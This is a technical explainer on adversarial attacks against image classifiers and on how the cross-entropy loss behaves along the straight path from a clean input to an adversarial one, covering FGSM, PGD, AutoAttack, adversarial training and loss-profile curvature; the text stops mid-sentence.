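# How the loss changes along the straight path from a clean input to an adversarial input

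## Adversarial inputs, attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial input is an input to a machine-learning model that someone has altered slightly to make the model fail. The usual example is a photograph that an image classifier labels correctly until an attacker changes the pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The classifier then gives a different label, often with high confidence. The unaltered photograph is the clean input x, with correct label y. The alteration is the perturbation δ, so the adversarial input is x + δ.

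Attackers usually find the perturbation δ by raising the classifier's loss, which measures how badly its output misses the correct label. The loss is low at the clean input x and high at the adversarial input x + δ. Along the straight path between them, it may climb steadily, or stay flat for a while and then rise sharply. This matters because some defences use a linear approximation of the loss near x instead of calculating it, and the approximation is inaccurate where the loss curves.

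### Logits, loss and margin

A classifier with K classes computes one score per class, the logits z_1, …, z_K, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that falls on the correct class:

ℓ(x) = −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j exp(z_j)

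A probability of 0.99 on the correct class gives a loss of about 0.01, a probability of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss cannot fall below zero and has no upper limit.

A second quantity, the logit margin, tracks the decision itself:

m(x) = z_y − (the largest z_i among the other classes)

The margin m is positive when the classifier is right, negative when it is wrong, and zero on the decision boundary. The loss ℓ always lies between log(1 + exp(−m)) and log(1 + (K − 1)·exp(−m)), and these bounds coincide when there are two classes. With ten classes, a margin of 10 therefore means a loss below 0.0005, while a margin of −10 means a loss between 10 and 12.2. A large change in the margin barely affects the loss while the margin stays well above zero, but changes the loss by almost the same amount while the margin is negative.

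The same asymmetry affects the input gradient ∇ℓ(x), the list of rates at which the loss changes as each pixel value changes. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write it out as

∇ℓ = (p_y − 1)·∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i·∇z_i

When p_y is close to 1, every coefficient in this sum is close to 0, so the gradient of the loss nearly vanishes even if the logits are changing quickly.

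### The budget

An attacker who may change an image without limit can simply replace it, so researchers choose a norm to measure the size of the perturbation δ and a budget ε that limits it. The two most common norms are ℓ∞ and ℓ2. The ℓ∞ norm of δ is its largest entry in absolute value, so the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around the clean image x is a cube in which each pixel value can change by up to ε, independently of the others. The ℓ2 norm is Euclidean length, and its ball is a solid sphere. Under either norm, x + δ must also be a valid image, with values between 0 and 1.

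Digital images store each colour value as one of 256 levels, which is why budgets come in fractions of 255. The usual ℓ∞ budget is 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 defended models at these budgets and at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Some older papers express ε in levels, writing 8 instead of 8/255.

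A perturbation budget in one norm has no exact equivalent in another. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255, a common ℓ∞ budget, gives a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Yet that ℓ2 budget lets an attacker change a single value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ budget forbids. A statement that the loss is "nearly linear near the input" therefore means little without the norm and the radius.

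### One step: FGSM and the linear explanation

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial inputs because they are too linear, whereas early explanations had blamed their extreme nonlinearity. The argument starts from a linear score w·x with n weights of average magnitude m̄. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the score by w·δ. Under an ℓ∞ budget, which lets each input value change by at most ε, the score rises most when δ = ε·sign(w), and the total increase is ε·m̄·n. This increase grows with n, while the ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε.

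For a linear classifier on CIFAR-10, changing every input value by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign raises the output by about 96 times the average absolute weight. If the signs are random instead, the changes mostly cancel, and with weights of equal magnitude the output typically changes by only about 1.7 times that magnitude. So a classifier can withstand random noise and still fail under a perturbation of the same size that lines up with its weights.

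For a network, the gradient at the clean input takes the place of the weights. The first-order (linear) approximation of the loss is

ℓ(x + δ) ≈ ℓ(x) + δ·∇ℓ(x)

and within the ℓ∞ ball its maximum lies at

δ = ε·sign(∇ℓ(x))

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) runs the network forward on x to get the loss and backward to get the gradient with respect to the pixels. It then multiplies the signs of the gradient by ε and adds the result to the image. A linear approximation predicts that this step will raise the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. With an ℓ2 budget, the corresponding step is ε·∇ℓ(x) divided by the gradient's length.

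Goodfellow and colleagues tested the method on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25. It raised the error rate of a simple softmax classifier to 99.9% and that of a maxout network (a deep network whose units each output the maximum of several linear functions) to 89.4%. They took the success of an attack that needs so little computation as evidence for the linear view.

The success of FGSM is weaker evidence than it seems that the loss is nearly linear in the input. FGSM only needs the signs of the gradient to be right, and they can be right even when the linear prediction of the loss is far off. Logistic regression, the simplest case in "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", shows this. For that model, FGSM finds the exact worst point in the ℓ∞ ball, and it raised the error rate on telling 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. Yet the loss is a curved, always increasing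 function of a linear score, so it is not linear in the input.

Goodfellow and colleagues gathered more direct evidence by moving one image of a 4 along the FGSM direction by varying amounts ε and plotting all ten logits of a maxout network. They described the logits as "conspicuously piecewise linear" in ε, with wrong classifications that stayed stable over a wide range of ε. A maxout network consists of linear maps and maxima, so its logits must be piecewise linear along any line. The plot also shows that the pieces were long enough to notice, though only for one image and one network. It shows the logits rather than the cross-entropy loss, which curves even when every logit changes linearly.

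### Many steps: PGD

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, recomputes the gradient as it goes. (The name is standard, although the attack climbs.) It starts at x⁰, either the clean input or a random point in the ball, and repeats

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π( xᵏ + α·sign(∇ℓ(xᵏ)) )

where α is the step size and Π, the projection, returns the point to the allowed region. For the ℓ∞ ball the projection is simple clipping: any pixel value that has strayed more than ε from its clean value goes back to the limit. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ε was 8 levels and training used 7 steps of 2 levels each. Those steps add up to 14 levels, enough to reach the edge of the ball and then travel along it. PGD's route is therefore usually crooked, and the straight line from x to its endpoint is a path that the attack itself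 never followed.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from many random points around the same images. The endpoints were far apart but had very similar losses, which suggested that other gradient-based methods are unlikely to find much higher ones. They also found adversarial perturbations whose dot product with the gradient at the clean image was negative. A linear approximation predicts that these perturbations lower the loss, but the actual loss is high. The loss is therefore unlikely to be close to linear over the whole ball of allowed perturbations.

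### Adversarial training

The same paper gave adversarial training its standard form, a min-max problem over the network's weights θ:

minimise over θ the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(θ; x + δ, y) ]

The attack carries out the inner maximisation, and training carries out the outer minimisation. In each round, the trainer draws a batch of images, runs PGD on them with the weights held fixed, computes the loss at the resulting adversarial inputs, and updates the weights to lower it. The attack must run again in the next round because the weights have changed. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies ignoring how the perturbation δ depends on the weights θ in the update, provided that the inner maximum is exact and the loss is smooth. Neither condition holds strictly for a modern network attacked with PGD, but the adversarial loss still fell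 steadily in the experiments.

Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM inputs, which cut its error rate on FGSM inputs from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error rate at 86.2%. Mądry and colleagues found that training on FGSM, a one-step attack, also helped against iterative attacks when ε was small, but not at ε = 8 on CIFAR-10. They attributed the difference to the loss behaving linearly only when ε was small. Their PGD-trained network correctly classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images, 56.1% of images attacked with FGSM and 45.8% of images attacked with 20 steps of PGD.

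### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier classifies correctly both before and after an attack, so a weak attack inflates it. Croce and Hein traced many inflated figures to ordinary PGD's fixed step size and cross-entropy loss. The loss is a problem because of the vanishing gradient described above. Multiplying all logits by a large constant changes none of the classifier's decisions, but it pushes p_y towards 1 and the computed gradient towards zero. When Croce and Hein ran PGD on a published CIFAR-10 defence, the gradient was zero at almost every pixel and the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make the attack effective. This is an example of gradient masking, where adversarial inputs exist but local gradients are a poor guide to finding them.

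Their remedy was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning:

- a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, run on the cross-entropy loss;
- the same method on a loss that divides the margin by another difference of logits, so that rescaling has no effect;
- FAB, which searches for a nearby point on the decision boundary;
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients at all and only queries the classifier's output.

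Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases, by more than 10% for 13 of the models. AutoAttack has since become the common benchmark because it makes results from different papers comparable, but it gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard that reports AutoAttack results, one CIFAR-10 model scores 75.28% under the standard attacks and 73.10% under an attack tailored to its design.

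The best CIFAR-10 accuracy under AutoAttack without such a correction is 74.97% for pixel changes of up to 8/255, so about a quarter of test images still fail. Wu, Song and colleagues reached this figure, with 95.76% accuracy on clean images, by adversarially training a large vision transformer on mostly synthetic images (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, 2025). RobustBench gives 44.04% for the 2017 method of Mądry and colleagues and 0.0% for an ordinarily trained network.

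### The price of the inner maximisation

Ordinary training needs one forward and one backward pass for each batch. PGD with k steps adds k more of each, so seven-step adversarial training takes roughly eight times as much computation as ordinary training, and ten-step training eleven times. Wu and colleagues trained the record network for 10,000 epochs with ten attack steps per update, processing 3.18 batches of 1,024 images per second on a large cluster of Google's AI chips. On ImageNet, where each pass takes more computation, the four models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) were trained with only three steps.

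The clean gradient, by contrast, costs a single extra backward pass, and under the linear approximation it settles the whole inner problem. The maximum over the ℓ∞ ball becomes

ℓ(x) + ε·‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁

where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. No search remains. A designer can penalise the size of the gradient, or penalise departures from linearity so that the approximation holds, or train on FGSM inputs and accept one step in place of many. Before 2017 researchers had turned to linearisation because they thought the inner problem intractable; since then the main attraction has been speed.

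The saving depends on the linear approximation staying accurate out to distance ε, and training itself can make it less accurate. FGSM training at 8/255 sometimes ends in catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse of robustness to multi-step attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network that collapsed this way, keeping 84.89% clean accuracy but scoring 0.00% under AutoAttack. The linear approximation always becomes accurate as δ shrinks towards zero, but whether 8/255 is small enough depends on the network, and finding out requires measuring the loss between x and x + δ.

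## How the loss along a straight path is defined and measured

An attack on a clean input x supplies a perturbation δ. With x and δ fixed, the loss at any point on the straight line from x to x + δ depends on a single number t:

φ(t) = ℓ(x + tδ), with t running from 0 to 1

The loss profile is the function φ(t) = ℓ(x + tδ) for t from 0 to 1. It starts at the clean loss φ(0) = ℓ(x) and ends at the adversarial loss φ(1) = ℓ(x + δ). Every point in between is a valid image within the budget, and its perturbation tδ is t times as large as δ in any norm. If the attack used a full 8/255 budget, the perturbation at t = 0.5 has size 4/255.

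### Slope, curvature and total rise

As t grows, pixel value i changes at the rate δ_i, and the loss responds to that pixel value at the rate given by the i-th entry of the gradient. Adding these effects over all pixel values gives the slope of the profile:

φ′(t) = δ·∇ℓ(x + tδ)

A profile can therefore be flat because the gradient is small or because it is large but nearly perpendicular to δ. The slope at the clean input, φ′(0), is the rise in loss that the linear approximation predicts for the whole path. For an FGSM perturbation, this slope equals ε·‖∇ℓ(x)‖₁, the highest value possible within the ℓ∞ budget, so a profile towards a PGD endpoint cannot start more steeply, even if it ends at a much higher loss.

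Differentiating again gives the curvature along δ:

φ″(t) = δᵀ·H(x + tδ)·δ

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the pixel values. A positive φ″ means the profile is getting steeper, and a negative φ″ means it is levelling off. Papers often report the spectral norm of H instead, which is the size of the curvature in the most curved direction. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, tracked this norm, divided by the gradient's length, along the path to an adversarial input. Multiplied by the squared ℓ2 length of δ, the spectral norm limits how large φ″ can be, but a high value may come from a direction that the path never takes.

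The total rise in loss is the integral of the slope:

φ(1) − φ(0) = ∫₀¹ φ′(t) dt

and the error of the linear prediction is a weighted integral of the curvature:

φ(1) − [φ(0) + φ′(0)] = ∫₀¹ (1 − t)·φ″(t) dt

The weight 1 − t is largest near the clean input because a bend there changes the slope for the rest of the path. Upward and downward bends can cancel, so a linear prediction may give the right loss at t = 1 even if it is wrong almost everywhere before it.

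These formulas assume a smooth loss, which many networks do not have. The common ReLU unit outputs zero for negative inputs and passes positive inputs through unchanged, which makes the logits piecewise linear in the input and puts kinks in the profile. The same problem arises for integrated gradients, a method from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) that divides a network's output among its pixels by integrating gradients along a straight line. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) argues that the theorem behind the method requires a continuously differentiable function, and supplies a version that covers deep networks. Along a straight line, the loss of a ReLU network has finitely many kinks, so integrating the slope over each piece between them and adding the results gives the correct total change in loss.

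In a ReLU network, the logits are linear in t between kinks, so φ″ there reflects only the softmax and the logarithm. The logits' slopes change only at the kinks, where φ″ does not exist. The curvature formula for the error of the linear prediction therefore needs an extra term, the sum of the jumps in φ′, each multiplied by the value of 1 − t at its kink. A Hessian computed by automatic differentiation omits these jumps, but the difference in φ′ between two values of t includes any jumps between them.

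### Choices that change the curve

The attack determines the perturbation δ, and therefore the line and its endpoint. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran five steps of PGD at 4/255 on ImageNet images and interpolated between each image and the result. They chose this fairly weak attack to save computation, and a stronger one could have led along a different line to a higher loss. The line also depends on the attacker's objective. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting Adversarial Robustness*, took directions from three objectives: raising the loss on the correct label, lowering the loss on the least likely label, and shrinking the logit margin.

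Halving the budget of an FGSM attack leaves the direction unchanged, so the new loss profile is the first half of the old one, stretched to the same width. A short enough piece of any smooth curve looks straight, so a straight profile at 1/255 is weak evidence about the profile at 8/255. With PGD, changing the budget usually changes the direction as well. Plots with t on the horizontal axis don't show these changes in length or direction, because t runs from 0 to 1 on every path.

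**The vertical axis.** Cross-entropy, logit margin and probability give differently shaped curves for the same network on the same line. Suppose there are two classes and the margin m falls in a straight line from 6 to −6:

| t | Logit margin | Cross-entropy loss | Probability of the wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 |
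| 0.75 | −3 | 3.049 | 0.953 |
| 1 | −6 | 6.002 | 0.998 |

The loss is flat and then climbs at a nearly constant rate, while the probability is sigmoid-like. *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) defines a soft margin loss, log Σ_{i≠y} exp(z_i) − z_y, which is a smooth approximation of −m. It shows that, for any number of classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy is the gradient of this soft margin loss multiplied by 1 − p_y. When the network puts 99% on the correct class, the cross-entropy profile is therefore one hundredth as steep as the soft margin profile at the same point. Since 1 − p_y is always positive, the two losses rise and fall together, so switching between them can create or remove a bend but not a peak.

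Yu and colleagues plotted the margin because cross-entropy plots have no visible decision boundary and look blank wherever the loss is low. Ye, Kannan and Prasanna (2024), in *Adversarial Training in Low-Label Regimes with Margin-Based Interpolation*, instead used the highest softmax score minus the score of the correct class. They plotted it along the line to a PGD endpoint for samples of 20 training images, and most of the curves never fell. For a labelled image, this quantity is zero until the classifier makes a mistake, and it cannot exceed 1. Because the measure has this flat start and ceiling by definition, a sigmoid-like curve is poor evidence that the loss itself is sigmoid-like.

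**Successful or failed attacks.** Ding and colleagues attacked 50 training images and 50 test images with PGD at 8/255 and plotted only the attacks that failed, so all of their curves end on the correct side of the decision boundary. This selection also limits the cross-entropy loss at the endpoint. If the correct class still has the highest probability among K classes, that probability is at least 1/K and the loss is at most log K, which is about 2.3 for CIFAR-10 and 6.9 for ImageNet. If a study keeps only successful attacks, every curve must cross the boundary.

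The loss curve can be plotted for a single image or averaged over many. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues averaged theirs over 1,000 images, which can hide large differences between images. For their ordinarily trained network, the gradient at the clean image had a mean ℓ2 length of 28.7 and a standard deviation of 93.8, so a minority of images with very large gradients can dominate the mean. If the loss rises steeply at different values of t for different images, the average curve rises gradually and fits none of them. This is one possible source of S-shaped curves.

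Ding and colleagues evaluated the loss at nine points between the endpoints. For a perturbation of size 8/255, neighbouring points are 0.8/255 apart, so a narrow spike in the loss could fall between them. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, avoid this problem for piecewise-linear networks by computing the output along a line exactly. Their algorithm follows the line through the network layer by layer and splits it wherever a unit switches on or off. The network is linear within each segment, so the outputs at the segment's ends determine the outputs between them. The method often takes seconds for networks with more than 60,000 units.

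Sotoudeh and Thakur applied the exact calculation to a network that advises aircraft on avoiding collisions. Sampled points along one line suggested a uniform stretch of "weak left" advice, but the exact calculation revealed a region of "strong left" inside it. They also checked integrated gradients on three CIFAR-10 networks. Users of that method are supposed to sample enough points for the pixel contributions to add up to roughly the right total. With that many points, the individual contributions were still off by 25–45% on average, so a roughly correct total is a weak check on what happens along the path. The paths there ran from a black image to a photograph, much longer than an adversarial perturbation, so the errors on a loss profile may well be smaller.

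Some training methods sample the path only to find where it crosses the decision boundary. Ding and colleagues use bisection, repeatedly halving the interval that contains a crossing. Ye and colleagues use a similar search to place training examples slightly beyond the boundary, which takes a few forward passes instead of another PGD attack. Both searches work best when the margin changes in only one direction along the path. If the path crosses the boundary three times, bisection finds one crossing, but not necessarily the one nearest the clean input.

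### Four similar-looking curves

Many papers plot loss against the number of PGD steps. This curve also tends to rise and level off, but PGD usually changes direction between steps, so the points need not lie on a straight line. The curve may not start at the clean input either. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, for example, Durgule (2026) started each recorded attack at a random point in the ball. A plateau in this plot means that the attack has stopped finding higher losses, but it doesn't show whether the loss flattens between x and x + δ. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues used such a plot alongside their straight-path curves to check that PGD had converged.

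A plot of loss against budget is closer to a loss profile. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, drew such curves for FGSM and PGD. FGSM uses the same direction at every budget, so its curve is a loss profile as long as no pixel value reaches 0 or 1. PGD starts again at each budget and can end in a different direction each time. A loss profile can fall as the distance from the clean input grows, but a curve of the true maximum loss at each budget cannot, because a larger ball contains all the smaller ones.

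The two curves can nevertheless lie close together. Ye and colleagues scaled each PGD perturbation back until the image was only slightly past the boundary, then ran a new PGD attack at that smaller budget. They divided the loss at the scaled-back image by the loss from the new attack. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), most ratios were near 1. The comparison covers only one point per path and used networks partway through adversarial training, so it does not show that the whole curves match or that the same holds for ordinary networks.

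Two-dimensional plots show the loss on a plane through the clean input:

ℓ(x + a·d₁ + b·d₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are two chosen directions. Vivek and Babu took the sign of the gradient for d₁ and random signs for d₂. Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, used the gradient and a direction orthogonal to it. With the gradient's sign as d₁, the line b = 0 is the FGSM profile. The profile towards a PGD endpoint appears only if that endpoint lies in the plane, and with thousands of dimensions to choose from it almost never does unless the researcher picks the plane to include it. Rugged terrain in such a plot therefore need not lie on the path of interest.

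The path between inputs can also be confused with a line through the network's weights. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations* (2020) plots the adversarial loss along the segment from the initial weights to the trained weights. The plot's horizontal axis can also run from 0 to 1, but each point belongs to a different network. The phrase "adversarial loss landscape" often refers to the loss as a function of the weights. Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, use it for the average worst-case loss within the budget as a function of the weights θ.

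Liu and colleagues found that the loss surface over the weights is more curved in adversarial training than in ordinary training, while *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) reports that adversarial training makes the loss surface over the input less curved. Both findings can be right, but they seem to conflict if the two surfaces are mixed up. Yu and colleagues compared the surfaces directly for two CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture and roughly 90% clean accuracy. Under attack at 8/255, one network's accuracy was 0.0% and the other's was 44.71%. Their loss surfaces over the weights looked equally wide and flat, but over the input the vulnerable network's loss had a much narrower valley around the clean image.

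### What a single line leaves out

A small example shows how little one profile can reveal. Take a two-class classifier with just two input values, u and v. The clean input is (0, 0), the ℓ∞ budget is 1, and the logit margin is

m(u, v) = 3 − u − c·u·v

for some constant c. At the clean input the gradient of the loss points along u, whatever the value of c, so FGSM moves to (1, 0). On that path v stays at zero. The margin falls from 3 to 2, the loss log(1 + exp(−m)) rises from 0.05 to 0.13, and the classifier remains correct.

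If c = 0, the margin is at least 2 everywhere in the square of allowed inputs, so no attack can succeed. If c = 20, the FGSM profile is the same, but the path to (1, 0.2), 11 degrees from the FGSM path, has the margin 3 − t − 4t². This path crosses the decision boundary at t = 0.75 and ends at a loss of 2.1. The loss is much higher at the corner (1, 1), where it reaches 18, and about 28% of the square is misclassified.

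The slope φ′ does not reveal the danger because it includes only the gradient's component along δ. Halfway along the FGSM path with c = 20, the full gradient is ten times as large in the v direction as in the u direction, so PGD would change direction there. Recording the size of the whole gradient along the path, as Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues did, would also help reveal the danger, which the profile alone does not.

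This also happens in real networks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) describes an ImageNet network trained on single-step adversarial inputs. Perturbations along the sign of the network's own gradient (the FGSM direction) were harmless, but an orthogonal direction found by attacking a different network was adversarial. A loss profile along the network's own FGSM direction would have made the network look robust.

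The loss at the end of a profile is only a lower bound on the highest loss in the ball. More restarts or a different attack may find a higher loss, but sampling more points along the original line will not reveal it.

A profile also doesn't show how much of the ball fails. Yu and colleagues found that the decision boundary was far from a CIFAR-10 image in a random direction but less than one pixel level away in adversarial directions. Their plots contained large misclassified areas, from which they inferred that large failing regions exist near natural images. But they had chosen the planes in those plots to contain an adversarial direction, and the area of a failing patch in such a plane does not determine its volume in 3,072 dimensions. Testing points drawn uniformly from the ball would estimate the volume directly. If none of 1,000 random points fails, the failing share is probably below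 0.3%, though PGD could still find an adversarial input in a few steps.

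## Why a loss curve can be S-shaped

Logistic regression under an FGSM attack has a loss profile simple enough to write down exactly. The model has two classes, and its logit margin is a weighted sum of the pixel values, with weights w, plus a constant. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the worst perturbation in the ℓ∞ ball lowers this margin by ε·‖w‖₁. A fraction t of the perturbation lowers it by the same fraction of that amount, so the margin falls in a straight line along the path:

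m(t) = m(0) − s·t, with s = ε·‖w‖₁

The resulting loss curve starts flat and then rises, but it never levels off. An S-shaped loss curve therefore needs some further cause.

### When the margin falls in a straight line

With two classes, the probability of the wrong class is

p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(m(t))) = σ(s·t − m(0))

where σ(u) = 1 / (1 + exp(−u)) is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The wrong class's probability is thus exactly a sigmoid in t. The cross-entropy loss is a different function, and so are its slope and curvature:

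φ(t) = log(1 + exp(−m(t)))

φ′(t) = s·p(t)

φ″(t) = s²·p(t)·(1 − p(t))

The slope of the loss is close to zero while the classifier is confidently right, s/2 at the decision boundary, and close to s once the classifier is confidently wrong. The curvature is never negative, so the loss curve keeps getting steeper until it is almost a straight line.

*Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization* (Moon, An and Song, 2019) gives a two-pixel example of this acceleration. Changing one pixel from −1 to 1 raises the loss by 0.57, and then changing the other raises it by 1.43, although each change lowers the margin by 2.

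The larger the clean margin, the flatter the start of the curve. With a clean margin of 10, the loss begins to climb at about 0.005% of its eventual rate, compared with 1.8% for a margin of 4 and 27% for a margin of 1. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021) compared the gap between the two highest logits in ordinary and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*. In the adversarially trained networks, the most common gap was near zero and few gaps exceeded 5, while the gaps in ordinary networks were much larger. A long flat start is therefore more likely in an ordinary network.

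Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, lengthened the flat stretch without retraining. They rescaled the logits of a CIFAR-10 network by multiplying its last-layer weights by factors from 0.25 to 50, then tracked the loss over 25 small PGD steps. For one image, the loss rose steadily from the first step at a factor of 0.5, but at a factor of 50 it stayed almost constant and then rose sharply. Their horizontal axis counts attack steps, but the formula predicts the same change along a straight line, because rescaling multiplies both m(0) and s without moving the decision boundary.

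Rounding can make the start of the curve completely flat. In single precision, 1 + exp(−17) rounds to 1, so at a margin of 17 the computed loss may be exactly zero. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes many failures of attacks based on the cross-entropy gradient to rounding and underflow.

More classes do not produce a plateau either. If each logit z_i changes at a constant rate a_i along the path, the curvature of the loss is

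φ″ = Σ p_i·a_i² − (Σ p_i·a_i)²

This is the variance of the rates, weighted by the class probabilities, so it cannot be negative. The loss of a ReLU network can therefore level off only at the kinks. Automatic differentiation ignores the kinks, so a quadratic approximation that uses the Hessian it computes cannot predict a plateau.

### Two worked examples

Suppose the margin falls in a straight line from 4 to −4, so s = 8. For comparison, consider the sigmoid loss φ(t) = 2·σ(10(t − 0.5)). The last column of the table gives the margin a two-class network would need to produce this loss.

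| t | Straight margin | Loss from straight margin | Sigmoid loss | Margin needed for sigmoid loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.013 | 4.31 |
| 0.25 | 2 | 0.127 | 0.152 | 1.81 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.693 | 1.000 | −0.54 |
| 0.75 | −2 | 2.127 | 1.848 | −1.68 |
| 1 | −4 | 4.018 | 1.987 | −1.84 |

The margin has to fall by 2.5 in the first quarter of the path and by 0.16 in the last quarter to produce the sigmoid loss curve.

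A Taylor approximation predicts the loss at t = 1 from the loss and its derivatives at the clean input. For the straight margin, the slope there is 8 × 0.018 = 0.144, so the linear prediction is 0.018 + 0.144 = 0.16. The curvature is 1.13, and adding half of it gives a quadratic prediction of 0.73. The sigmoid loss has a slope of 0.133 and a curvature of 1.31 at the clean input.

| Value at t = 1 | Straight margin | Sigmoid loss |
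|---|---|---|
| True loss | 4.02 | 1.99 |
| Linear prediction from the clean input | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Quadratic prediction from the clean input | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cubic prediction from the clean input | 2.18 | 2.93 |
| Tangent at t = 0.5 | 2.69 | 3.50 |

The linear and quadratic predictions are nearly the same for the two curves, although one ends at twice the loss of the other. Near the clean input, both curves grow almost exponentially, and their behavior there doesn't indicate whether the growth will later become linear or level off. Using higher derivatives doesn't help, because the Taylor series at the clean input converges only up to about t = 0.64 for the straight margin and t = 0.59 for the sigmoid loss. At t = 1, adding more terms therefore eventually makes the prediction worse.

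Extending the tangent at the midpoint underestimates the later loss for the straight margin, where the loss is still getting steeper, and greatly overestimates it for the sigmoid loss, which is steepest at the midpoint. An estimate based on the gradient halfway along the path can therefore be too low or too high, depending on whether the loss later levels off.

### When the margin stops falling

If the margin can bend, the curvature of the two-class loss has a second term:

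φ″ = p·(1 − p)·(m′)² − p·m″

The loss curve bends downwards when m″ exceeds (1 − p)·(m′)². Suppose the margin is falling at a rate of 8. At the decision boundary, where p = 0.5, m″ must exceed 32 for the loss to start levelling off, but at a margin of −4 it need only exceed 1.15. A slight slowing of the margin's fall is therefore enough to produce a plateau once the classifier is confidently wrong, while the same slowing near the boundary would leave the curve bending upwards.

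This slowing requires logits that are nonlinear in t, because a switch to a different wrong class cannot cause it. If all logits were linear in t, the margin would be the lowest of several straight lines, so it would fall faster each time a new wrong class had the highest logit among the wrong classes.

In real networks, the gradient does change along the path. Sotoudeh and Thakur split the line from a clean image to its FGSM version into segments on which the network is exactly linear. The gradient on these segments differed from the gradient at the clean image by more than 250% on average. However, they compared whole gradients, and much of the difference may be perpendicular to the path, where it doesn't affect the loss curve.

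*Adversarial training may be a double-edged sword* (Rahmati, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Dai, 2021) examines the logits along the path. For one ImageNet image, the difference between the correct and the adversarial logit was closer to linear in an adversarially trained network than in an ordinary one. The paths stopped at the decision boundary, so they did not cover the region beyond it, where the loss would flatten most easily if the margin changed more slowly.

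Low curvature beyond the decision boundary is not evidence that the loss has reached a plateau. Walter and colleagues tracked a measure of curvature with respect to the last layer's weights, proportional to Σ p_j·(1 − p_j), during a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. It peaked at the boundary and then fell to nearly zero. They describe the loss there as reaching a plateau in the text, but as still increasing in a figure caption. The low curvature is consistent with either description, because when the margin falls in a straight line, φ″ also vanishes on the wrong side of the boundary, where the loss climbs fastest. A plateau over attack steps could also have occurred simply because each step was 2/255, so a pixel value could reach the 8/255 limit after four steps and move no further.

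### The slope at a worst-case endpoint

It is tempting to think that the loss must level off at the adversarial input because the attack has found a maximum. Suppose that x + δ really is a local maximum of the loss over the allowed region. This region is convex and contains x, so points just before the end of the path also belong to it, and their loss cannot exceed φ(1). For t slightly below 1,

(φ(1) − φ(t)) / (1 − t) ≥ 0

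and letting t approach 1 gives φ′(1) ≥ 0. The slope at the end cannot be negative, so a profile that is still falling at t = 1 has not ended at a local maximum.

If the maximum x + δ lies strictly inside the ball, the path can continue slightly past t = 1 without breaking the budget, and the loss there cannot exceed its value at x + δ. The slope φ′(1) must therefore be zero if the loss is smooth. If x + δ is on the edge, continuing would leave the ball, so the loss may still be rising steeply at t = 1.

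For the ℓ∞ ball the slope has an exact formula. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) gives the general conditions for a maximum over this ball, and they apply to each pixel value separately. A pixel value at its upper limit must have a gradient entry that is positive or zero, one at its lower limit must have an entry that is negative or zero, and one in between must have an entry of exactly zero. Multiplying each gradient entry by the matching entry of δ and adding the results gives

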